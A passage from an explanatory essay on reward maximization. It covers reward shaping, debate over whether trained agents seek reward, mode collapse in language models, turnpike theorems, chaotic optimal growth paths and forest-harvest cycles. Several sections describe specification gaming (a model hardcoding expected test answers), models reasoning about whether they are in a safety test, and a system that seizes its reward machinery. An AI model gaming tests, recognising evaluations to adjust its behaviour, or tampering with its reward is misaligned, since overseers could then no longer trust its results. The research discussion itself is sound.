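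DeepMind (2020) puts the CoastRunners boat in the same category because the points for targets acted as shaping rewards that did not come from a potential, and they changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. A designer could reward progress along the course and subtract points for going backwards, so that a lap of the lagoon would earn nothing overall. But this works only because people can say what the boat was supposed to do. Potential-based shaping preserves whatever policy was best under the original rewards, so if the points really were the goal, it would preserve the circling too.

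### Rewards for improvement

The problem in the bicycle example can arise in other tasks. Over any period, a quantity's total rise minus its total fall equals its final level minus its initial level. In a finite world, this difference can never exceed the gap between the quantity's highest and lowest levels. An agent rewarded only for rises can therefore keep earning rewards forever only if it also makes the quantity fall by just as much in total.

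An agent of this kind would also choose long, steady improvement followed by sudden collapse over small, frequent rises and falls. On a staircase with *n* steps and a single drop from top to bottom, each round earns *n* points in *n* + 1 moves. With a hundred steps, that is 0.99 points per move, nearly twice the 0.5 earned by going up and down one step. People who value a life that gets better over time presumably don't want this pattern.

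Designers rarely want improvement for its own sake either. They reward it because it usually leads to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. The Copenhagen agent was rewarded for heading towards its destination, which is a means of arriving there.

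Rewarding intermediate steps does not necessarily make an agent go in circles. The 2025 paper *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* examines language models that learn to find a path through a network. One of its schemes rewards the model for reaching the target and deducts a point whenever it jumps between places that have no link. A model that circles along real links without reaching the target earns nothing.

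### Whether trained agents want reward at all

The rewards shaped the boat's behavior, but that does not mean it was trying to get reward. Alex Turner, who led the paper *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people draw this inference too easily. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward, and he expects reinforcement learning to produce few such agents.

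He argues that rewarding a neural network strengthens the processing that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens processing such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button changes its network, but nothing in its past has strengthened a desire for button presses. If it cares about rubbish, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually turn the robot into a machine that presses buttons and neglects the rubbish.

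The theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner replies that their conditions fail in the real world. They require the agent to take account of every rewarding state, however remote, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Training that selects for reward also need not produce an agent that wants reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things. If reward always comes with reaching a red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward.

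This limits what we can learn from the boat. If OpenAI had stopped training the agent and then removed the points from the lagoon, the agent would presumably have kept circling. The loop theorem explains why training favoured circling, but it doesn't predict what the agent would do in a different game.

Critics replied that real reward functions have flaws, so a capable system can sometimes score higher by doing whatever earns reward than by doing its task. Training should therefore favour that policy, at least in a system that understands its situation well enough to tell when the two differ. Turner had objected that such a policy may never arise, in which case training could not favour it.

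Part of the dispute depends on the algorithm. In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning through a model of the world. A planner that predicts the reward of each course of action and picks the one with the highest is, by design, much closer to a reward maximizer. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms.

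The answer also depends on whether high reward is the target of the training process or of the trained agent. Turner describes a talk in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio presented trained agents as reward maximizers. A commenter suggested Turner and Bengio were talking about different things, since the training process searches for a policy with high reward even if the resulting policy has other aims. Turner accepted the distinction but thought Bengio had meant the trained agents.

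Language models complicate Turner's case because they learn about rewards from text before reinforcement training begins. Partly for this reason, Turner now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022. He still distinguishes it from *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. A coding model that writes the expected test answers into its program has gamed its specification, whether or not reward is its goal.

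Behaviour in training can't easily settle the question. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) points out that very different motives fit the same training record. An AI might want reward itself, seek reward as a means to something unrelated, or have a collection of habits that happened to work. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls such collections "kludges". In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that seemed to have learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a game level, but had learned to run right because the coin was always there. They test language models for reward-seeking by giving them contrasting beliefs.

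Broader training may produce more reward-seeking. Practice at writing sonnets doesn't reinforce a habit for solving mazes, but working out what earns reward can help with both. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, explores this in a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough, even when it starts out rare.

Observations of real models point the same way, though less clearly. OpenAI researchers found that by the end of one period of capabilities training, models reasoned so elaborately about their situation that it was hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training. This reasoning was sometimes wrong, as when a model recognized a safety test but misjudged which behaviour the test would reward. A discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes a related finding that reasoning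 about the reward process also increased when researchers gave safety-trained models further capabilities training. The researchers had not studied this in depth, and a model that thinks about reward does not necessarily value it above everything else.

A system that valued the reward signal itself, and controlled the machinery that produces it, could set the signal to its maximum and hold it there. That would be the kind of fixed point the loop theorem predicts. The theorem doesn't predict where a bundle of habits will end up, because a bundle of habits has no single number that it adds up over time.

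### Sameness and repetition in language models

Language models sometimes repeat themselves within an answer and sometimes give nearly the same answer every time. Reward maximization explains the similarity across answers much better than the repetition within one.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the usual training setup, in which the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. A reward model, a separate network that rates answers, gives a single score at the end. The text only grows, so no state can recur, and even repeating a sentence creates a new state. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a reward maximizer will repeat itself within an answer. It would do so only if the reward model rated repetitive text highly. Flawed reward models can favour degenerate text when training optimizes their scores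 too hard.

A language model can also get stuck without any reward training. Suppose it always picks the most likely next word and bases that choice only on the last few thousand words. If it writes for long enough, it must enter a loop, by the same counting argument as for a stationary policy, even though it isn't maximizing a total. That argument allows extremely long loops, but real ones are often short because a sentence that has just appeared twice is likely to appear again.

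Across answers, the situation is different. Each new conversation with the same prompt starts from the same state, and if one answer has the highest score, a reward maximizer gives that answer every time. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety *mode collapse*. The usual countermeasure, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* explains, is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the original model, divided by a number β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. The best policy then mixes its answers:

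$$p(\text{answer}) \;\propto\; p_0(\text{answer})\; e^{\beta\, r(\text{answer})}$$

Here *p*₀ is the original model's probability for the answer and *r* is its reward. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the better one appears every time without a penalty, about 73 per cent of the time with β = 10, and more than 99.99 per cent of the time with β = 100. The remaining variety comes from the original model and the penalty, because variety does not increase the reward.

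Training can also make answers alike in form without making them good. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that gets some reward for putting its answer in the required format and some for getting it right. If the problems are too hard for it, the format reward rises to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, and the model produces confident, neatly boxed, wrong answers. Training improved the part of the reward the model could earn, but maximizing the full reward would also require correct answers.

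Variety can disappear even when two answers earn the same reward. Suppose both start out equally likely, and a simple learning rule raises the probability of each rewarded answer by a tenth of its distance from 1. The expected change in either probability is zero, but chance moves the probabilities up and down, and they settle only when one answer has taken over. The probability that two newly sampled answers differ starts at one half and shrinks by an average of 1 per cent with each update, reaching about 2.5 per cent after 300 updates. Common algorithms compare each reward with an estimate of the model's expected reward. If that estimate is exact, two equally good answers produce no update, and the drift stops.

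## An economy that saves: settling down, alternating, or chaos

In 1928 the British mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. In the models that grew out of his question, a planner chooses how much people consume in every future year to maximize their total satisfaction. The Bellman equation still gives a stationary policy for this problem. But the state is now the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, which can take any value within a range. With infinitely many states, the counting step fails, and a stationary policy no longer has to end in a loop.

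### A planner's yearly choice

In the simplest version, the economy begins each year with a stock *x* and produces an output that depends on *x*. The planner divides the output between consumption and next year's stock *y*. All capital wears out within the year, so *y* consists entirely of new savings. Suppose output is 10√*x* and the reward is the natural logarithm of consumption:

$$r(x, y) = \ln\left(10\sqrt{x} - y\right)$$

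The logarithm makes this a concave reward, which rises ever more slowly as consumption increases.

The reward depends on both this year's stock and next year's, so two planners with the same stock today get different rewards if one saves more. The planner is therefore rewarded for a transition between states, which fits the premise more loosely than the cottage example, where warmth depended only on the room. Each pair of stocks could count as one state, like the links in Mathieu and Wilson's network, but the planner could then stay only in states whose two stocks are equal.

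With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the best policy is to save 45 per cent of output every year. The stock rises from 1 to 4.5, 9.5, 13.9, 16.8 and 18.4, and keeps rising towards 20.25. Consumption rises from 5.5 towards 24.75. A stock that the best policy maintains, such as 20.25, is a fixed point of the policy, which economists call a *steady state*.

This economy's stock gets closer to 20.25 every year without reaching it, so the economy never repeats itself exactly. But people living there couldn't tell the later years apart.

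### Why an even path wins

Suppose the planner doesn't discount and alternates the stock between 16 and 36. In one year output is 40 and saving takes 36, which leaves 4 to consume. In the next year output is 60 and saving takes 16, which leaves 44. The average reward is 2.59. If the planner instead holds the stock at 26, halfway between the two, consumption is about 25 every year and the average reward is 3.22.

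The same reasoning covers any plan whose stocks stay within bounds. Each year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so over *T* years the average closing stock and the average opening stock differ by only (final stock − initial stock)/*T*. This difference goes to zero as *T* grows, so in the long run the average transition leads from a stock to itself. Because the reward is concave, the average reward cannot exceed the reward for the average transition. Holding the best stock therefore gives a long-run average reward at least as high as that of any loop.

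In the small world of A, B, C and D, looping between D and C beat staying in B because there was no state halfway between D and C where the agent could stay. A planner with a continuous stock and a concave reward can always stay at a halfway state.

The best stock to hold without discounting is 25, which gives a consumption of 25. An argument from the 1960s limits how long a good plan can stay away from it. Put a price of 1/25 on each unit of capital, the satisfaction that one more unit of consumption would bring at the best stock. Then every possible transition satisfies

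$$\ln\left(10\sqrt{x} - y\right) + \frac{y - x}{25} \;\le\; \ln 25$$

with equality only when *x* and *y* are both 25. When we add this up over many years, the price terms cancel except for the first and last stocks, just as the potentials cancelled in reward shaping. What remains is a small loss for every year away from 25. For example, a planner who has a stock of 25 and consumes 20 loses about 0.023.

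A rival planner could move to 25 within a few years and stay there, with only a limited, one-time loss. Any plan whose losses add up to more than that falls permanently behind the rival. The best plan can therefore spend only a limited number of years outside any given band around 25, and that limit is the same whether the horizon is a thousand years or a million.

Results like this are called *turnpike theorems*. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named them in 1958 after American toll motorways. The quickest route between two distant towns is usually to drive to the motorway, stay on it for most of the journey, and leave it near the end.

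### The exact conditions

Discounting weakens the argument because losses in the distant future count for little. Their discounted total may be smaller than what the planner loses by moving to the steady state, so the argument works only if the planner is patient enough. José Scheinkman proved a theorem for this case in 1976. Augeraud-Veron, Boucekkine and colleagues (2024), in *Fifty years of mathematical growth theory*, state it for an economy with one consumption good and any number of capital goods, under the following conditions.

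1. Output in every industry is a smooth, concave function of capital and labour that increases with each input. Doubling all inputs doubles output, but the supply of labour is fixed or grows at a constant rate, so adding capital alone brings diminishing returns.
2. Satisfaction is a smooth and strictly concave function of consumption. An extra unit is worth more and more without limit as consumption falls to zero, and less and less towards nothing as consumption grows.
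3. The discount factor is above some threshold below 1, and the threshold depends on the economy.

There is then exactly one steady state, and the best path converges to it. Scheinkman proved this in two steps. He showed that a patient planner's best path must come near the steady state at some point, and that any best path that comes near enough converges to it. The second step relies on the reward curving downwards in every direction around the steady state, so that the average of two different transitions earns more than the average of their rewards.

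A planner who doesn't discount needs a similar condition for the path to settle down. The economist Lionel McKenzie proved in 1968 that the best path approaches the set of transitions that cause no loss at the right prices. If that set contains only one transition, the path settles down. If it contains several, the path may keep moving among them.

This result supports a flat future more strongly than the loop theorem does. It doesn't need a finite number of states, it allows rewards for transitions, and it predicts a single steady state, whereas the loop theorem allows a loop of any length. But it adds an important assumption, concavity, which may not hold for a forester or a diner.

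An economy can settle down even without concavity. Augeraud-Veron and colleagues describe work by Dechert and Nishimura on economies with one kind of capital in which returns increase at first and diminish later. The best stock still moves in one direction and approaches a steady state, but there can be a threshold below which it shrinks to zero and above which it grows to a positive level. A poor economy and a rich one may therefore end in different steady states under the same policy.

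In *A multidimensional, nonconvex model of optimal growth*, Bosi and Ha-Huy (2023) study an economy with several kinds of capital. They prove, without assuming convexity, that the best path converges to the set of steady states. Their proof uses the net gain from investment and doesn't require the capital stocks to move in one direction.

### Bread, wine and a permanent swing

A small example credited to Martin Weitzman and Paul Samuelson shows what can happen when the reward is concave but not strictly so. Imagine a village with one unit of labour a year. It spends part of the labour on baking bread to eat at once, and the rest on making wine to drink next year. If *x* is this year's wine and *y* is the labour spent on next year's, there are 1 − *y* units of bread, and the reward is

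$$r(x, y) = \sqrt{x(1-y)}$$

Bread and wine are worth more together. In a year with plenty of wine, bread is especially valuable, so the villagers bake a lot and make little wine. The next year, wine is scarce and extra bread adds little, so they make wine again.

To find the best policy, compare the costs and benefits of a little more wine. Making it costs bread this year, and drinking it adds to the reward next year, multiplied by γ. The two balance along a path that returns to its starting point after two years if

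$$\frac{x}{1-x} \cdot \frac{y}{1-y} = \gamma^2.$$

In the steady state, *x* and *y* both equal γ/(1 + γ), or about 0.474 when γ is 0.9. If the village starts with 0.8 units of wine, the first fraction is 4, so the second must be 0.81/4, and next year's wine is 0.168. Applying the same rule to 0.168 gives 0.8 again, so the village alternates between these two amounts forever. Any other start except the steady state also leads to alternation between two amounts, the starting amount and one other.

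We can check that no other plan does better. The total from this policy is

$$V(x) = \frac{\sqrt{\gamma^2 + (1-\gamma^2)\,x}}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

With *s* = γ² + (1 − γ²)*y*, the reward for choosing *y*, plus γ*V*(*y*), equals *a*√(1 − *s*) + *b*√*s*, where *a*² = *x*/(1 − γ²) and *b* = γ/(1 − γ²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(*a*² + *b*²), which is *V*(*x*). The Bellman equation therefore holds, and the alternating policy reaches the maximum.

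Starting from 0.8, alternating is worth 5.162, while moving straight to the steady state and staying there is worth 5.143. Settling down therefore loses the village some value, even though its reward includes no bonus for change.

The swing persists at every discount factor because doubling both the wine and the bread doubles the reward, so the reward rises in a straight line when the two grow in proportion. Without discounting, a village that alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 units of wine gets rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, an average of 0.5. A village that always makes half a unit also gets 0.5. The turnpike theorem requires that averaging the two transitions raise the reward, which it doesn't do here.

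### A little more curvature

Changing the exponents so that they add up to less than 1 makes the reward *x*ᵃ(1 − *y*)ᵇ curve in that direction too, so it is strictly concave.

| Reward | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents 0.5 and 0.5 | Alternates, with a size that depends on the start | Alternates, with a size that depends on the start |
| Exponents 0.55 and 0.44 | Ends up alternating between about 0.99 and 0.004 | Settles at 0.53 |
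| Exponents 0.4 and 0.4 | Settles at 0.33 | Settles at 0.47 |

With exponents of 0.55 and 0.44, the outcome depends on patience. At γ = 0.9, a village that starts near the steady state overshoots it every year, but each deviation is about 19 per cent smaller than the last. At γ = 0.5, the deviations grow until the village devotes almost all its labour to wine in one year and almost none in the next. The change happens at a discount factor of exactly 2/3. In general, if *a* is above one half and *b* is below it, the threshold is

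$$\gamma^* = \frac{b\,(2a-1)}{a\,(1-2b)}.$$

This threshold is below 1 for every such pair of exponents whose sum is less than 1, as we would expect from Scheinkman's theorem.

Ramsey's planner never alternates, however impatient, because a larger stock means more output and it is best to save some of the increase. In the village, more wine this year leads to less next year. Augeraud-Veron and colleagues trace this difference in two-sector economies to the technology. If consumption goods need more capital relative to labour than capital goods do, a larger stock raises the consumption that the economy gives up for each additional capital good. A small stock can then follow a large one.

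### Any smooth rule can be the best policy

In *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986) proved that a planner's best path can be far less regular than alternation, which is still a loop. For any twice differentiable rule that turns this year's stock into next year's, they showed how to construct a growth problem with a concave reward and a small enough discount factor in which that rule is the best policy.

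A simple version of the idea works backwards from the answer. Choose the rule *h*(*x*) that the planner is to follow and a concave function *v*(*x*) that is to be the value of each stock. Then define the reward as

$$r(x, y) = v(x) - \gamma\, v(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(y - h(x)\big)^2.$$

Adding the discounted future value γ*v*(*y*) cancels the middle term, leaving *v*(*x*) minus a penalty for departing from the rule. The planner therefore follows the rule, and the total is *v*(*x*), as required.

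The difficulty is keeping the reward concave. Subtracting γ*v*(*y*) adds a convex term in *y*, so the penalty must be concave enough to outweigh it, which it can be when γ is small.

For example, let *h*(*x*) = 4*x*(1 − *x*), the *logistic map*, with stocks between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.03 and *v*(*x*) = 40*x* − 4.5*x*², the reward is concave over the whole range. It also rises with the present stock and falls as the planner saves more, as it should in a growth model. The best policy for this ordinary-looking objective is the logistic map.

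Starting from 0.3, the stock goes to 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088, 0.321 and 0.872. A second planner who starts from 0.301 follows nearly the same path at first, but after ten steps the first planner has a stock of 0.04 and the second has 0.62. Mathematicians call this *chaos*. The rule contains no randomness, but tiny differences at the start grow until the paths are far apart.

The path from 0.3 never returns to an earlier stock, because each stock has twice as many decimal places as the one before. The first four stocks are exactly 0.3, 0.84, 0.5376 and 0.99434496.

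This reward is arguably contrived, since the chaotic rule is written into it, so economists have looked for chaos in models they use for other reasons. Khan and Mitra (2020), in *Complicated Dynamics and Parametric Restrictions in the Robinson-Solow-Srinivasan (RSS) Model*, study a standard two-sector economy and solve for the best policy when the discount factor is below the amount of labour needed to make one machine. They find chaos over parameter ranges too large to dismiss as a coincidence.

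Their evidence includes best paths that repeat every three periods. If a continuous rule for a single stock has a loop of length three, it also has loops of every other length, and starting points from which the stock never settles into any loop. Those starting points can be so rare that nobody would begin at one, so a loop of length three is weaker evidence of lasting irregularity than it may seem.

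### How impatient the planner must be

Mitra and Sorger (1999), in *Rationalizing Policy Functions by Dynamic Optimization*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for a rule and a value function to solve a concave problem. They proved that every Lipschitz continuous rule, meaning one whose steepness stays within a finite bound, can be a best policy. This includes rules with sharp corners, such as the *tent map*, which doubles a stock below one half and turns a larger stock *x* into 2(1 − *x*).

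Tapan Mitra and Gerhard Sorger also worked out how patient a decision maker can be when a particular rule is the best policy. The logistic map can be a best policy only if the discount factor is at most 1/16, assuming the value function has finite curvature. The tent map can be one only if the discount factor is below 1/4.

These limits come from a restriction on how fast two best paths can separate. Let *x*ₜ and *z*ₜ be the stocks on the two paths, and let *V*′ be the value of one more unit of stock. Measure the gap between them by

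$$G_t = (x_t - z_t)\,\big(V'(z_t) - V'(x_t)\big).$$

This gap is never negative, because an extra unit is worth less to the planner who has more. When the reward is concave, the gap can grow by a factor of at most 1/γ per step. When the two stocks are close together, the gap is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between them. Near a fixed point, that distance can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1/√γ per step.

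The logistic map multiplies small stocks by nearly 4, so it requires 1/√γ to be at least 4, which means γ can be at most 1/16. The tent map stretches distances by 2, so γ can be at most 1/4. At γ = 0.9, the largest possible factor is about 1.05.

If a period is a year, these discount factors imply absurd impatience. At 1/16, a planner would take one unit of reward now over fifteen units next year. But a period in a growth model can also stand for a generation. Over thirty years, a discount factor of 1/4 corresponds to an annual discount of about 4.5 per cent, which is within the range of ordinary interest rates, and 1/16 corresponds to just under 9 per cent.

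Nishimura, Sorger and Yano showed in *Ergodic chaos in optimal growth models with low discount rates* (1995) that for every discount factor between 0 and 1, infinitely many growth models with strictly concave rewards have chaotic best policies. Until then, chaos had seemed to require heavy discounting in every case. The chaos they proved is *ergodic*, meaning that irregular paths arise from almost every starting stock.

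The limit on separation still applies, so chaos under a patient planner has to be slow. At γ = 0.99, if the curvature of the value function stays within fixed bounds, small differences can grow by at most about half a per cent per step on average. At that rate, a difference takes nearly 1,400 steps to grow a thousandfold. Under the logistic map, small differences double on average at each step, so the same growth takes about ten steps.

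### Why the two results agree

Patience can guarantee a steady state even though chaos can occur at every level of patience, because the patience required depends on the economy. For each economy it covers, a turnpike theorem gives a threshold below 1, and the best path settles down when the discount factor is above it. Nishimura, Sorger and Yano show that for any given discount factor, there is an economy in which the best path is chaotic. No single threshold therefore works for all economies.

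The village illustrates this with alternation in place of chaos. With exponents of 0.55 and 0.44, it settles down if γ is above 2/3. With exponents of 0.505 and 0.4945, the threshold is about 0.89, so a planner with γ = 0.8 settles down in the first village and alternates in the second. Moving the exponents closer to one half can bring the threshold as near to 1 as we like. But for any fixed exponents, a patient enough planner settles down.

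As the threshold approaches 1, the reward approaches the original square root, and averaging two transitions gives almost no benefit. A uniform theorem has to exclude such sequences of economies. Augeraud-Veron and colleagues report that Guerrero-Luchtenberg found stronger assumptions under which the turnpike result holds uniformly and chaos vanishes as the discount factor tends to 1.

The fear of a flat future concerns a maximizer that has one reward function, faces one world, and cares about the very distant future. The turnpike theorem is the more relevant result here because it fixes the reward function and the world before setting the level of patience. If the reward is strictly concave and the world meets the theorem's other conditions, enough patience leads the maximizer to a steady state. Nishimura, Sorger and Yano's result shows that we cannot say how much patience is enough without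 knowing the reward function and the world, so even a discount factor of 0.999 might be too low.

### A fixed rule without a fixed state

On a continuous range of stocks, a stationary policy need not lead to a steady state or any other loop. The planner who follows the logistic map from 0.3 applies the same formula to the current stock every year, without randomness, yet never has the same stock twice.

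The stock can keep taking new values while staying between 0 and 1, because that range contains infinitely many. But it must come close to earlier values. If we divide the range into a thousand equal bands, at least two of any 1,001 successive stocks must fall in the same band. The inhabitants would hardly notice a difference of a thousandth in their capital, but under a chaotic policy that difference can grow until later years look nothing like those that followed the earlier stock.

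This kind of variety would give Yudkowsky little comfort. The chaotic economy has one kind of capital, and its years differ only in how much of it there is. The villagers bake and make wine in changing proportions, but they never invent a third activity. The planner doesn't value the changes either. When γ = 0.03 and the logistic map is the best policy, a planner who starts with a stock of exactly 0.75 does best to stay there forever, because the map gives 0.75 again.

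## A forest under harvest: a constant whole made of cycling parts

Ramsey's planner can bring the capital stock close to its best level and keep it there. A forester can't do this with a stand, a patch of trees planted at the same time, because the stand yields timber only when someone fells it, and then it has to grow again from seedlings. Each stand therefore cycles through planting, growing and felling.

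Foresters have worked on the timing of this loop for centuries. Tahvonen (2004), in *Optimal Harvesting of Forest Age Classes*, traces the earliest ideas to the early 15th century. In 1849 the German forester Martin Faustmann published a way of valuing a single stand that also gives the best age for felling it. If a stand yields *b*ₐ units of timber at age *a*, and the owner always replants at once at no cost, a newly planted stand is worth

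$$\frac{\gamma^a\, b_a}{1-\gamma^a}.$$

Suppose a stand yields 1 unit of timber if felled at age two and 1.6 if felled at age three. An owner who doesn't discount compares the timber per year of growth, which is 0.5 at age two and 0.53 at age three, and waits the extra year. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the stand is worth 1.78 if the owner fells at two and 1.68 at three, so an impatient owner fells earlier.

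A forest contains many stands, so the owner must also decide how to spread their ages. The traditional ideal is a *normal forest*, in which trees of every age up to the felling age cover equal areas, so that the same amount is ready to fell every year. Tapan Mitra and Henry Wan asked in 1985 and 1986 whether a planner like Ramsey's would choose such a forest.

In this model, the state is the area of land under trees of each age. Every year the planner decides how much of each age to fell and replants that land immediately, while the remaining trees grow a year older. The reward depends on the total timber felled, so it is a reward for a transition, as in the saving economy.

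The planner has much more control over the forest's distant future than over its next year. In *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, Khan and Piazza (2009) prove that if trees live at most *n* years, the planner can turn any forest into any other within *n* years. One way is to clear all the land, then cut and replant part of the youngest growth each year until the forest has the desired mix of ages. But the planner can't make trees age faster, so the land under two-year-old trees next year can't exceed the land under one-year-old trees now.

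### Felling everything or felling half

Suppose trees ripen at age two, and a ripe tree can stand another year without gaining or losing timber. The forest has an area of 1, and all of it starts out ripe. If the owner cuts everything whenever it is ripe, the yearly harvests are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. If the owner cuts half now and half next year, and then cuts each half whenever it is ripe, the harvest is 0.5 every year.

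Both plans average 0.5 units of timber a year. If the benefit of timber is linear, meaning proportional to the amount, an owner who doesn't discount has no reason to prefer one plan to the other. With any discounting, felling everything at once is better, because the second plan delays half the timber by a year without yielding any more.

With a concave reward, the even flow has an advantage. If the benefit is the square root of the harvest, felling everything at once gives 1 and 0 in turn, an average of 0.5, while the even flow gives √0.5, or about 0.71, every year. With discounting, the two plans are worth

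$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sqrt{0.5}}{1-\gamma},$$

so the even flow is better when γ is greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

The owner isn't limited to these two plans. If the owner fells a share *x* in the first year and the rest in the second, and repeats this forever, the plan is worth (√*x* + γ√(1 − *x*))/(1 − γ²). The best share is 1/(1 + γ²), which lies between one half and the whole.

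| Plan, with square-root benefit | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell everything every second year | 1.10 | 1.56 | 5.26 |
| Fell half every year | 1.01 | 1.77 | 7.07 |
| Alternate between the best two shares | 1.15 | 1.82 | 7.08 |
| The best two shares | 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

No other plan does better from this start. An owner with a strictly concave reward and a discount factor of 0.9 therefore lets the harvest swing between 0.55 and 0.45 forever, even though a constant harvest is available.

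### Why some of the swing remains

To even out the harvests, the owner has to move land from the larger age class to the smaller one, which can only be done by felling it a year later. The delay multiplies the value of all future timber from that land by γ. The owner gains from the delay only if the harvests differ enough in size that the higher value of timber in lean years outweighs this loss. When the harvests are nearly equal, timber is worth almost the same in both years, so the delay is not worthwhile.

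With square-root benefit, moving land is worthwhile only if the smaller harvest is less than γ² times the larger. At γ = 0.9, the owner therefore accepts lean years that yield as little as 81 per cent of the timber of good years. A forest that starts out divided 52 to 48 or 50 to 50 keeps its proportions forever. A forest with a more uneven split than the owner accepts moves to the edge of the accepted range and then cycles.

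*Revisiting the Mitra-Wan Tree Farm* (1994) studies this simplest case, in which trees live for two periods. It describes a continuum of optimal cycles under small discounting, and these cycles persist when the model changes slightly. The village that made bread and wine also had a continuum of cycles, but a little more curvature in the reward removed it. The forest's cycles come from the rule that trees can't age faster than a year at a time, which a slight change in the reward doesn't affect.

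The harvest swings less when the owner is more patient, but cycles can still be optimal at every discount factor below 1. At γ = 0.99, the smaller harvest can be as low as 98 per cent of the larger. Only for an owner who doesn't discount at all must the best harvest be perfectly even. In the saving economies covered by Scheinkman's theorem, by contrast, the best path settles down once γ passes some threshold below 1.

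Salo and Tahvonen (2002), in *On Equilibrium Cycles and Normal Forests in Optimal Harvesting of Tree Vintages*, proved that such cycles exist under discounting and worked out when they are stable. Economists had suspected for some time that a discounting owner would not reach the forester's ideal, but one earlier numerical example had been analysed incorrectly.

### Straight stretches in the benefit

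Mitra and Wan had shown that, without discounting, a strictly concave benefit leads to an even flow, while a linear benefit allows cycles. Many realistic benefits are neither strictly concave nor linear. For example, a sawmill might pay full price for logs up to its capacity and a lower price for the rest, so the graph of the benefit is two straight lines that meet at a bend.

Khan and Piazza (2012), in *On the Mitra-Wan forestry model*, replaced the two separate cases with one condition. It uses a straight line that touches the graph of the benefit at the even-flow harvest and never passes below the graph. If the line and graph coincide on both sides of that harvest, small swings cause no loss and can go on forever. If they meet only at that harvest, or if that harvest is at the end of the stretch where they coincide, the forest converges to an even flow under every plan that loses only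 a limited total compared with it. For concave benefits, this condition is necessary and sufficient for convergence.

In the two-year forest, the even-flow harvest is 0.5. If the sawmill's capacity is 0.6, the owner can alternate between harvests of 0.4 and 0.6 and sell every log at full price, so the average benefit is the same as with an even flow. If the capacity is 0.5, some logs from any larger harvest must go to the buyer who pays less, and the forest settles into an even flow. The benefit has no smooth curve in either case.

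Khan and Piazza also consider a planner who inherits a forest and must hand it on after a fixed number of years in a prescribed state, possibly the same state it started in. When their condition holds and there is no discounting, the forest stays close to the even flow in all but a limited number of years, as in other turnpike theorems. They regard this as some reassurance that a planner who converts the forest in the meantime doesn't betray the trust of later generations.

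### Land that can do something else

The cycles under discounting depend on the land having no other use. Salo and Tahvonen added a competing use, such as farmland. If the best steady state contains both woods and farmland, the swings in the harvest shrink and the woods approach the normal forest.

The two-year example shows why. A field earns the same return in every year of a two-year cycle, because both age classes are always standing and the farmed area stays constant. At the margin, land planted for a lean year and land planted for a good year must each be worth as much as that field. If timber were more valuable in lean years, the owner would plant some fields with trees that ripen in those years and farm some of the land cleared in good years. The owner would continue until the harvests matched, and would then no longer have to delay felling to even them out.

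The competing use can also take over all the land. In *Deforestation and optimal management*, Piazza and Roy (2015) showed that the best plan is never to plant another tree if and only if converting the last piece of land to other uses is worth at least as much as growing trees on it, whatever the felling age. The forest then disappears within the lifetime of one tree, whatever its starting state.

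In the two-year forest with γ = 0.9, suppose planting is free and the first unit of timber has a marginal value of 1. Deforestation is then best if even the least profitable field returns at least 0.47 a year per unit of land. With a square-root benefit, deforestation is never best, because the first trace of timber is worth more per unit than any field. A benefit from living trees, such as carbon storage or recreation, also makes deforestation less likely. Piazza and Roy cite earlier work in which the owner values old trees that nobody fells, and that model can have a continuum of steady states.

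### One forest, two descriptions

Whether the forest that yields 0.5 every year stays in one state depends on what the state records. In Mitra and Wan's description, the state is "half the land under one-year-old trees, half under two-year-old trees", which is the same every year, so the forest is at a fixed point. But if the land is divided into a northern and a southern stand and the state records the age of each, the northern trees are ripe one year and the southern trees the next. The same forest under the same policy is then in a loop of length two.

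Both descriptions are legitimate, because a state must contain everything relevant to what can happen next but can also include extra detail. If the two stands are equally large and fertile, the area under each age is enough to determine the possible harvests. A map of the stands contains this information and some more. The total area of forest would be too coarse a description, because it doesn't show whether any timber is ripe.

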